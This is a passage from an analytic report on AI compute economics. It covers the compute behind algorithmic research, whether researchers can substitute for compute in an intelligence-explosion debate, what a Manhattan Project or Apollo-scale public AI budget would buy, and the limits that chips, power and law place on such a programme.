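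The other 27 have become more expensive over time. The FLOP behind a new method grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) and the speed of the hardware by a factor of 2.1 (1.4 to 2.8), which Barnett summarises as requirements doubling every year. Performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers spent more on each method. If the trends hold, the median method of 2028 would need about 1e24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. At today's prices, that much compute would cost about $1.4 million.

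Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under a legal limit. He considered limiting total operations to about 2e21 FLOP, the training compute of GPT-2, and limiting hardware to eight H100s. Each limit would have ruled out only about half the methods. He concluded that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow the improvement of algorithms dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

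Barnett's table of 36 methods allows a check on both results. The limit on operations would still allow 21 of them, including the nine that used negligible FLOP. The result for hardware is weaker because Barnett could find the hardware for only 23 methods, of which 13 or 14 fit within eight H100s. Of the 13 with no hardware figure, ten took more than 1e22 FLOP, so leaving them out makes a hardware limit look less restrictive than it would be. Eight H100s could in principle have done the computation for DeepMind's scaling study, but they would have needed about a year.

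By Barnett's estimates, all 36 methods on the list together took about 1.5e24 FLOP. That much compute would cost $2.1 million and is 4 per cent of what Llama 3.1 405B's final training run used. The 11 methods that used the most compute account for 98 per cent of the total. Academics led seven of the 36. Six of those took less than 1e21 FLOP, and the seventh, a 2024 study of training text, took 1.25e23 FLOP.

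### The large tests behind small experiments

Barnett's total of $2.1 million is far below the billions that companies spend on experiments, and he explains why. He counts only published experiments, so failed ideas and early trials are missing. He also leaves out the research that each method built on, everything developed for closed models, and all post-training methods. His totals are therefore a lower bound on what researchers used, but they may have needed less, because people who have little compute use it more carefully.

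The strongest objection is that most of the first papers did not show that their methods work in large models, and a method is of little use to a frontier developer until someone has shown that. Barnett's own list contains some evidence of the extra computing power this takes. A 2022 study of 8-bit training used 5.5e21 FLOP, and a 2023 follow-up that tried 8-bit numbers on large language models used 1.1e23, about 20 times as much. OpenAI researchers used 6.6e22 FLOP on a way to teach models to fill gaps in the middle of a text, and DeepSeek used 8.6e22 to test it again for its own models.

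Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen the objection. If the most valuable methods are the ones whose advantage grows with compute, small experiments will underestimate their value, and researchers may reject some whose benefits only appear at larger scale. Somebody limited to eight H100s could have written the transformer paper, but could not have found out that the transformer would be hundreds of times more efficient than its rivals at the scale of later models.

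The same results suggest that most of the gains from better algorithms went to those who trained large models. Earlier research found that language models became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues account for a factor of about 3,400, or 2.1 a year, which is below Epoch's central estimate of 3. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that came from adopting transformers and DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. At small scales, around 1e16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved by a factor of only about 20 over the whole period, less than chips did.

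Barnett and his critics are partly answering different questions. Barnett's list shows that researchers with little compute can invent things. It is much more doubtful that they could do so as productively if nobody ran large tests, because in the period he studied somebody else was always available to run them.

### Whether researchers can make up for a lack of chips

If more or better researchers could replace compute, a programme with few chips could make progress by hiring. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Whether researchers can replace compute became a prominent question because AI systems may soon do much of the work of AI researchers. If that extra labour can replace compute, progress could speed up enormously without any new chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. If it cannot, the new researchers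 will have to wait for experiments to finish.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They assumed that research effort depends on compute K and labour L as follows:

effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute. Suppose both inputs have equal weight, and a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips. Effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58 and 3.2-fold if σ is 1. If σ is zero, effort does not rise at all, because every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to be useful.

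The study collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, one per company per year. When chips get cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will shift towards compute. The size of that shift gives an estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The estimate was 2.58, which suggested that the two were good substitutes.

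They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because useful experiments must grow as frontier models grow. They calculated this number by dividing the company's research compute by the compute in its training runs. On this measure, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

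The two answers conflict because computation got cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while near-frontier experiments got more expensive because training runs grew so fast. Companies bought much more computation per researcher as its price fell, which looks like substituting compute for researchers. But they also spent a growing share of their money on compute even as experiments became more expensive.

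The data are not good enough to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. σ would not change if the true share were a different constant, but it would if the share varied over time. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason, since they in effect assumed that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The first estimate is also fragile, as a different way of pricing compute moved it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the point where inputs stop being good substitutes.

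Their model includes a term for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size is as informative as a full one, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A fixed ability to extrapolate does not change σ. But a laboratory that got steadily better at extrapolating could do more research with the same chips, so the evidence on small models is directly relevant to this dispute.

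Others dispute the pessimistic answer. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need, so compute would become less of a limit as research advanced. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, the same algorithms also improve the frontier run, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same. Another argument is that compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude over the past decade, so if compute and researchers were close to perfect complements, one of them should have become a hard limit by now. This is evidence against a strict limit on raw compute, but it is less strong against a limit on near-frontier experiments, whose number may not have changed nearly as much.

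In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill (2025) estimated how much better algorithms get when research inputs double. A value above 1 would let AI systems that do research improve themselves faster and faster. Their figures for OpenAI since 2022 give a value of about 0.96. Their estimates from counts of published papers have central values above 1, but very wide ranges.

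These estimates all assume that compute grows along with labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending. If that share also measures its contribution, adding researchers without adding chips delivers only a third of the returns, and all their central estimates fall below 1. Greenblatt's formula in the previous section gives compute a smaller exponent, 0.45, which would cut the returns by a little under half, so any estimate above 1.8 would stay above 1. The disagreement therefore depends on compute's exponent, which nobody has measured directly.

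Papers published in 2026 have made little further progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the role of that compute to future work.

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistics on company spending will add little, and suggest experiments instead. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Another would test how many methods that work in small runs still work in large ones. Few people outside the companies could do the second experiment properly, because a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run.

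## What a budget the size of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would buy

To run its own tests at frontier scale, a government would need a fleet of chips like those of the leading companies. The best-known proposal on that scale came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on relations with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

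The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so the project could have received chips ahead of other buyers.

The recommendation does not specify an amount of money. The comparison also has critics. Gibbons (2026), for example, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

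### Two historical yardsticks

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025) took the share of American GDP that each programme cost in its most expensive year and applied it to an economy of about $30.5 trillion. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today. For the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon, they used 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion.

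The second figure is too high for Apollo alone, because it covers the whole of NASA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, published in 2009, compares the two programmes directly:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
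| Average cost per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak year, share of federal spending | 1% | 2.2% |
| Peak year, share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |

NASA received $4.5 billion in 1966, Apollo's peak year, and spent $3.0 billion of it on Apollo. If $3.0 billion was 0.4 per cent of GDP, NASA's whole budget was about 0.6 per cent, so the 0.8 per cent behind the $244 billion figure looks high even for the agency. A budget that matched Apollo's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year, the same as for the Manhattan Project. The $244 billion is better treated as a high estimate.

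Scaling by GDP also gives much larger sums than adjusting for inflation. One year at $244 billion would pay for both historical programmes from start to finish, even after the inflation since 2008. GDP share is a reasonable measure of a country's effort, but Berg and Ho assume three consecutive years at the peak rate, whereas the Manhattan Project and Apollo each held their peak only briefly. The Manhattan Project's planners initially expected to spend about $148 million between 1942 and 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946.

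### Three years of buying chips

Berg and Ho ask how large a training run the United States could do if it spent $244 billion a year for three years. Their formula is:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar × 100 days × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2e29 FLOP

| Step | Factor | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | $244 billion a year |
| Share spent on hardware | × 0.8 | $195 billion a year |
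| Three yearly purchases, with hardware improving 1.3-fold each year | × 3.99 | $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Peak speed per dollar, 16-bit | × 2.2e10 FLOP/s | 1.7e22 FLOP/s |
| Length of the run, 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.5e29 FLOP |
| Utilisation | × 0.4 | 5.9e28 FLOP |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | × 2 | 1.2e29 FLOP |

The fourth line gives a price-performance of 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar, which at the H100's 16-bit peak speed means about $45,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network. The other fifth of the budget pays for everything except hardware. On these assumptions, the project would buy the equivalent of 4.3 million H100s in the first year, 5.6 million in the second and 7.3 million in the third, or 17.3 million in total. The three years would cost $732 billion.

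A training run of 1.2e29 FLOP would use about 240 times as much compute as Grok 4's and 5,600 times as much as GPT-4's. Berg and Ho write that it would use about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's, which fits their rounder headline figure of 2e29 FLOP.

The assumption that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year looks cautious. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, or roughly 1.49-fold growth a year. Using 1.49 in the formula raises the result to 1.4e29 FLOP.

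The assumption about how the project would use its chips matters more. In the formula, every chip works on one training run for 100 days. The project could do its experiments earlier, on the chips from the first two purchases, but it would have to stop all other work during the run. Companies don't operate like this. OpenAI, for example, spent about a tenth of its 2024 R&D compute budget on final runs. If the project used its full fleet for a year and gave final runs the same share, they would total about 4e28 FLOP, a third of Berg and Ho's figure.

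### Pooling the chips that companies already buy

For their second estimate, Berg and Ho calculated how many AI chips the United States would have by the end of 2027 if sales kept growing as before, then assumed that a single project controlled most of them. This estimate does not require the government to buy any chips.

They multiplied Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023 and 2024 by the American share of the world's AI computing power, then wrote the hardware off evenly over four years. This valued the AI hardware then in the country at about $99 billion. Extending the sales trend added an average of $230 billion of new hardware a year. They calculated that the old and new hardware together would amount to 27 million H100e, need 7.4 gigawatts and perform about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days.

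That last figure does not follow from their other assumptions. With the 40 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic of the first estimate, the calculation is:

27 million × 1.979e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = 1.8e29 FLOP

To reach 3e29, the chips would have to average 65 per cent of their peak speed, which is higher than any measurement Epoch AI collected from earlier large runs. Berg and Ho don't explain the difference. The corrected figure of 1.8e29 changes their conclusion little, because it is close to their headline figure of 2e29.

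But the number of chips may be too low. Berg and Ho left out Google's TPUs, which they put at about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported that the world already had more than 15 million H100e. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, written for the scenario *AI 2027*, expected 18 million at the end of 2025 and 100 million at the end of 2027. His 2025 figure was close to Epoch AI's current estimate that chip makers had sold about 20 million by then. If his 2027 figure is also right, 27 million would be only about a quarter of the world's total. He also expected most of the world's AI data centres to be in the United States.

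### What each budget buys

The same method gives the fleet size for a smaller budget. Each row of the table is a single purchase, with a fifth of the money spent on things other than hardware. The last two columns use a newer price.

| One-off budget | H100e at mid-2025 price | Share of OpenAI's fleet at end of 2025 | H100e at 2026 price | 100-day run at 2026 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 17,800 | 1% | 32,000 | 2.2e26 FLOP |
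| $10 billion | 178,000 | 10% | 320,000 | 2.2e27 FLOP |
| $50 billion | 890,000 | 51% | 1.6 million | 1.1e28 FLOP |
| $122 billion | 2.2 million | 125% | 3.9 million | 2.6e28 FLOP |
| $244 billion | 4.3 million | 250% | 7.7 million | 5.3e28 FLOP |

The mid-2025 price is about $56,000 per H100e, including the fifth of the cost that isn't hardware. The 2026 price is about $32,000. This assumes that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion and would hold 1.2 million H100e if filled with Nvidia's GB200s. The true price would be a little higher if the gigawatt includes power for cooling.

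Dean expected an even lower price, $20,000 per H100e in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027, but his figures are averages over all buyers. He estimated that in 2024 Google spent about $22,000 on servers for each H100e it added and Microsoft about $39,000, mainly because Google makes its own chips. Epoch AI's data are consistent with this. Google's TPU v6e offers 3.6e12 bit-operations per second per dollar, or about $4,400 per H100e for the chip alone. A government would have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia, whose profit margins are much higher, so its costs would be closer to Microsoft's than to Google's.

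A $1 billion computer would be large for academic research but small for a frontier developer. Even at mid-2025 prices, it could repeat all the computation behind Barnett's 36 published training methods in less than a week. At 2026 prices, it could match Llama 3.1 405B's final run in under three weeks, but it would need more than seven months to match Grok 4's. By then, a run of that size would no longer be at the frontier.

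For $10 billion, a government could build a machine capable of about 2e27 FLOP in 100 days. That is four times the compute of Grok 4's training run, and somewhat more than 100,000 GB200s would provide in three months, which is one guess at the length of GPT-6 Astra's training run. But the machine would have only about a fifth of the H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the project would also have to run its experiments on it.

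A single purchase on the Manhattan Project's scale would give a government roughly as much computing power as one private company. At 2026 prices, $50 billion would buy a fleet larger than Anthropic's at the end of 2025 and slightly smaller than OpenAI's. $122 billion would buy 3.9 million H100e, slightly more than the 2.9 to 3.8 million that OpenAI could rent with its 2026 compute budget.

At $1.50 to $2.00 per H100e-hour, $10 billion would rent between 570,000 and 760,000 H100e for a year, about twice as many as it would buy. Purchased chips keep working after that year, so buying is cheaper for a project that lasts more than about two years. A government that needed chips quickly might have to pay more to rent them. At the $4.50 an hour that Google is probably paying SpaceX, $10 billion would rent only about 250,000 H100e for a year.

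### Private spending

In 2024, $244 billion was about as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent on capital expenditure in the whole year. Much of that money went on data centres and the equipment inside them. Since then their spending has nearly tripled. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the companies' own forecasts for calendar year 2026:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
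|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

A yearly budget of $244 billion would be about a third of that total, and $122 billion about a sixth. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so they now spend the equivalent of an Apollo-sized yearly budget in about three and a half months. Their spending is about 2.4 per cent of American GDP, three times the share that Berg and Ho used for Apollo.

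The comparison favours the companies in some ways. Their spending is worldwide, whereas Berg and Ho scaled the public budget to the American economy. It also includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and AWS runs a great deal of computing unrelated to AI. At Alphabet, about 65 per cent of spending on technical infrastructure in that quarter went on servers and networking, and the rest on data centres that could last up to 40 years.

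Dean estimates that AI servers took about 44 per cent of the four companies' capital expenditure in 2024, and from their announced budgets he expected 57 per cent in 2025. If the share stayed at 57 per cent in 2026, the companies would spend about $415 billion on AI servers. The project would have $195 billion a year for hardware, nearly half as much. That is more than a third, but the 57 per cent figure is a forecast from early 2025, and the share may well have risen since.

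Capital expenditure figures also leave out some private construction. Meta, for example, has committed to pay only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of new data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then rent. SpaceX, which is not among the four companies, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. In 2027, SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres, which would be more in a single year than the highest public budget considered here.

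The four large companies also expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for the large cloud companies. At either figure, a $244 billion budget would be between a fifth and a quarter of the companies' spending.

The four companies may not be able to keep this up. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and investments, was $62 billion over the four quarters to September 2026, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. Amazon's fell from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). A government can run deficits for longer than a company can, which might give a public project an advantage if investors lost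 patience.

### New money or pooled chips

In the first estimate, the government uses public money to buy new chips. In the second, it combines under one organisation the computing power that companies already own or have ordered.

New money helps only if it leads to more chips. Berg and Ho noticed that $244 billion a year was about what they expected American companies to spend on AI hardware anyway. If a project spent that much on top, chip makers would need to roughly double their American sales. Until factories expanded, the project would have to outbid the companies for the same chips, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that they ignored the effect of the extra demand on prices. A DX rating would put the project's orders first without it having to outbid anyone, but the companies would then wait longer for their chips. Many buyers have also reserved supplies far ahead. By the end of September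 2026, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, although these cover more than chips.

In principle, consolidation would work immediately, because the chips are already running. Berg and Ho calculate that it would give the project four to five times as much computing power as the largest single developer. The largest training runs grow by about that factor each year, so consolidation alone would allow a run of a given size about a year sooner.

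Epoch AI's later estimates of the companies' fleets allow a check on that figure. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers had a combined 6.1 million H100e, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI, which had the largest fleet of the five. With training runs growing fivefold a year, pooling those fleets would gain about nine months. To reach four or five times OpenAI's fleet, the project would need between 7 and 9 million H100e, and would have to take chips from other uses, such as recommending videos or running cloud customers' software.

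The government would need to negotiate with only a few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Consolidation would also cost money, unless the government took the chips without paying. Renting all 6.1 million H100e at $1.50 to $2.00 an hour each would cost $80 billion to $107 billion a year, a little less than a Manhattan-sized budget. At the $4.50 that Google is probably paying, it would cost about $240 billion a year. Neither estimate includes compensation for the companies' lost business. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing power serves customers, so a project that used the whole fleet would have to shut down ChatGPT.

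Most of the two-year acceleration that Berg and Ho estimate therefore comes from concentrating chips, and very little of it requires new public money. If the largest private run grew fourfold a year after Grok 4, it would reach about 1.4e28 FLOP by the end of 2027. The pooled run of 1.8e29 FLOP is 13 times as large, which at that growth rate is a lead of a little under two years. Pooling the chips accounts for a factor of four or five, and the remaining factor of about three comes from using far more of them for a single run than a company would. If private runs grew fivefold a year instead, the lead would be only about 15 months.

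### Starting later

Berg and Ho's date of late 2027 no longer holds. It depended on a project that began buying or pooling chips in 2025, but no such project began, and two of the three years of purchases in their formula have nearly passed. The White House has compared its Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, with the Manhattan Project. But the economic historian Adam Tooze points out in his column *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'") that private companies are paying for the data centres, first from their own cash and now increasingly with money raised on Wall Street.

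The same formula can also be applied to a later start. If a project spent $244 billion at 2026 prices on computing power at the end of each of 2026, 2027 and 2028, and hardware improved 1.3-fold a year, it would have about 31 million H100e. If all of them were working soon after the last purchase, a 100-day run could finish by the middle of 2029 and total about 2.1e29 FLOP. This is larger than the 1.2e29 in the original estimate because the hardware would be cheaper, but it would come a year and a half later.

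Private runs would also grow in the meantime. If the largest grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 3e29 FLOP by the middle of 2029, and the public project would be behind even after spending $732 billion. Growth might slow to about 3.6-fold a year once runs stop getting longer, in which case the largest private run would be about 8e28 FLOP and the project would lead by roughly nine months. Under Epoch AI's 2024 projection that 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by the end of 2030, the lead would be about a year and a half.

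Dean's forecast suggests that private companies could soon have fleets the size of the one Berg and Ho imagined for a national project. He expected each of the two or three largest developers to have 15 to 20 million H100e by the end of 2027, compared with 17.3 million in Berg and Ho's first estimate. OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold in 2025 and would have to grow about 3.2-fold a year after that to reach the middle of Dean's range.

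## Chips, electricity, time and staff as limits on a fast public programme

The calculations so far leave out the time it takes to turn money into running computers. In late 2026 the largest maker of AI chips cannot meet existing demand, and a site with several gigawatts of electricity takes years to build. A large training run also needs preparation that extra chips do little to shorten.

### Chips and memory

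Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the three months to late October 2026, an annual rate of about $430 billion. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers still wanted more than the company could supply (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A project with $244 billion a year would have $195 billion for hardware, equal to 45 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at that annual rate.

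If Nvidia's output is fixed for a year, and its other customers keep spending $430 billion while the project adds $195 billion, the same chips will sell for $625 billion. The price rises by 45 per cent, so the project and everyone else get 31 per cent fewer chips than they budgeted for. A $10 billion programme, with $8 billion for hardware, would raise the price by only 2 per cent.

A new buyer would probably have to wait and pay more. Nvidia has kept its prices on existing orders even though its own costs have risen, but it plans new prices for its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of renting AI chips had already risen about 30 per cent that year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. OpenAI planned to spend about $34 billion more on compute in 2026 than in 2025. A $244 billion project would add several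 times as much new demand.

Nvidia orders its parts from other companies years ahead. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package, which sits on a small board called a substrate. By late October 2026 Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and most of the latest increase was for memory over several years. About $203 billion of the total falls in fiscal 2028. Judging by its profit margin, Nvidia's costs are about 28 per cent of its selling price, so $203 billion of parts would support very roughly $725 billion of sales. A public project that did not want to take chips from Nvidia's other customers would need the same suppliers to produce even more.

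New capacity arrives slowly. Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, has agreed to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times, but Nvidia expects the addition only in the third quarter of 2028. Taking over factory lines that now make phone processors would not solve the problem. Packaging and memory were scarcer than silicon in 2024, when Epoch AI estimated that two million H100s would use only about 5 per cent of the output of one advanced production process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors.

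### Electricity

Berg and Ho concluded that electricity would not hold up a national project, because the 27 million H100e in their pooled estimate would need only 7.4 gigawatts. Their assumptions lead to that figure as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 with its share of the server | 10,200 W ÷ 8 | 1,275 W |
| Cooling and electrical losses | × 1.1 | 1,403 W |
| All the chips | × 27 million | 37.9 GW |
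| Later chips use less power for the same work | ÷ about 2.05 | 18.5 GW |
| Utilisation | × 0.4 | 7.4 GW |

Berg and Ho assume that hardware becomes 40 per cent more efficient each year but do not give the overall saving, so the 2.05 is the value that reproduces their answer.

The last step, which applies a factor of 0.4 for utilisation, is almost certainly a mistake, because utilisation measures arithmetic, not electricity. Moving data also takes power, as do the memory, the network and the rest of the server, so a busy chip can draw close to full power while doing less than half of its peak arithmetic. Without the factor of 0.4, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts.

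Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 1,260 watts for each H100, compared with roughly 1,450 for a chip, its server and its networking at full power. For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI counted 1,700 watts for each of 16,000 chips, or 27 megawatts in total, although the run averaged only about 35 per cent of the chips' peak speed. Cottier and colleagues assume that Nvidia hardware draws 75 per cent of its rated power on average, which would reduce the project's average to about 14 gigawatts, though the site would still need connections that could carry the peak.

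| | Power |
|---|---|
| 27 million H100e, Berg and Ho | 7.4 GW |
| 27 million H100e, without the utilisation factor | 18.5 GW |
| OpenAI's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW |
| Colossus 2, November 2026, estimated from its chips | about 1.25 GW |
| New York City, average use | 5.7 GW |

The corrected figure is nine or ten times the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, depending on whether OpenAI's figure includes cooling, and about 15 times the power of Colossus 2, the largest known AI site. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which is more than half of the project's total.

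Berg and Ho pointed out that American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, enough for the 7.4 gigawatts in their estimate. The corrected project, at 18.5 gigawatts, would need more than two years of additions on that scale. The United States has built faster, adding an average of 25 gigawatts of gas generation a year between 2000 and 2010. At Berg and Ho's prices, the power stations for the corrected project would cost about $20 billion, less than 3 per cent of their three-year budget of $732 billion.

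Smaller programmes need much less electricity. At $38 billion per gigawatt of data centre, a $10 billion computer draws about 0.26 gigawatts. A single $122 billion purchase draws about 3.2 gigawatts, as much as two or three sites the size of Colossus 2.

A project that pooled existing chips would need little new electricity, because those chips already have power. It would have to spread its training run over many sites, as Google reportedly did on a smaller scale for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI examined an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking American data centres. Each update of the model would require signals to travel the loop twice, which would take about 0.11 seconds, so a 300-day run could fit in about 240 million updates. Epoch expected the links available by 2030 to carry enough data for a run of at least 3e29 FLOP, which is larger than Berg and Ho's run. Nobody has published a run near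 that scale across distant sites.

### Which limit comes first

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* sets out how long each kind of expansion takes, from the decision to spend the money:

| Main task | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
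| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending typically adds roughly a year to the wait, though some projects are faster and others slower. SpaceXAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, is due four to five years after Meta began planning it. Epoch expected the longer waits to slow the growth of companies' compute budgets. By 2026 this had not happened at OpenAI, whose budget had grown faster than the 2.2-fold a year that Epoch extrapolated.

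In Epoch AI's 2024 projection, electricity limits the size of training runs in 2030 more tightly than chips do. A single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support a run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, while chip production would allow 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

In late 2026 chips, and memory in particular, are scarcer than electricity, at least for a buyer with somewhere to put them. Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, which would not be the case if most of its customers had no power for new chips. Nvidia has reason to make its products look scarce, but it also expects its profit margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent in the following quarter because its parts cost more, which suggests the shortage is real.

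For a new site, electricity may well be the longer wait. According to a 2026 episode of the podcast SuperDataScience, the large cloud companies attribute delays to grid connections, which take 18 to 36 months, and transformers, which take another 18 to 24. A podcast is weak evidence, but a recent Nvidia deal is consistent with it. In August 2026 the company guaranteed payments that could reach $105 billion so that a developer could secure land, power and buildings in Ohio. Kress has called such deals a priority for future financing, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026).

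### The Defense Production Act

The United States government can speed up a programme in ways that a company cannot, including by using the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them first, and that Title III lets the president offer financial incentives to expand production. The government invoked the Act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. The DX rating that the USCC wanted for an AI project would be a Title I priority, and the Manhattan Project had a similar priority.

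The Act gives the government less control over electricity than Berg and Ho suggest. They write that the government could use it to requisition electricity from plants near an AI site. But Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The government would need another legal basis to seize a power station.

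A priority order also cannot make a full factory produce more. In October 2026 the administration said it would spend $150 million under the Act to raise fuel production, but an energy adviser quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* said "there is no slack in U.S. refining". Memory and chip packaging factories also have little spare capacity. Most of them are in Taiwan and South Korea, where an American priority order has no direct force, so it could only move the project up Nvidia's own queue. A war over Taiwan, which is one of the likelier reasons for starting such a project, would cut off much of the supply.

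Title III could pay for new factories and power equipment, but a president's decision to use it does not supply the money. The effect of the administration's energy decisions will probably depend on funding and on how the Department of Energy carries them out, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Defense Production Act determinations could reshape domestic energy and infrastructure strategy*. The Act's main powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, although the administration was still announcing spending under it in October. A bill in Congress would extend the Act by five years but set conditions on the use of Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service.

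### Federal land and permits

The government also owns large sites with room for data centres. The Department of Energy listed 16 places in 2025 where it could invite companies to build. One was Portsmouth, a closed uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March 2026 that it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company, for a campus of up to 10 gigawatts. SB Energy plans to build 10 gigawatts of generation beside it, at least 9.2 of it from gas, with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding. It has also agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and substations.

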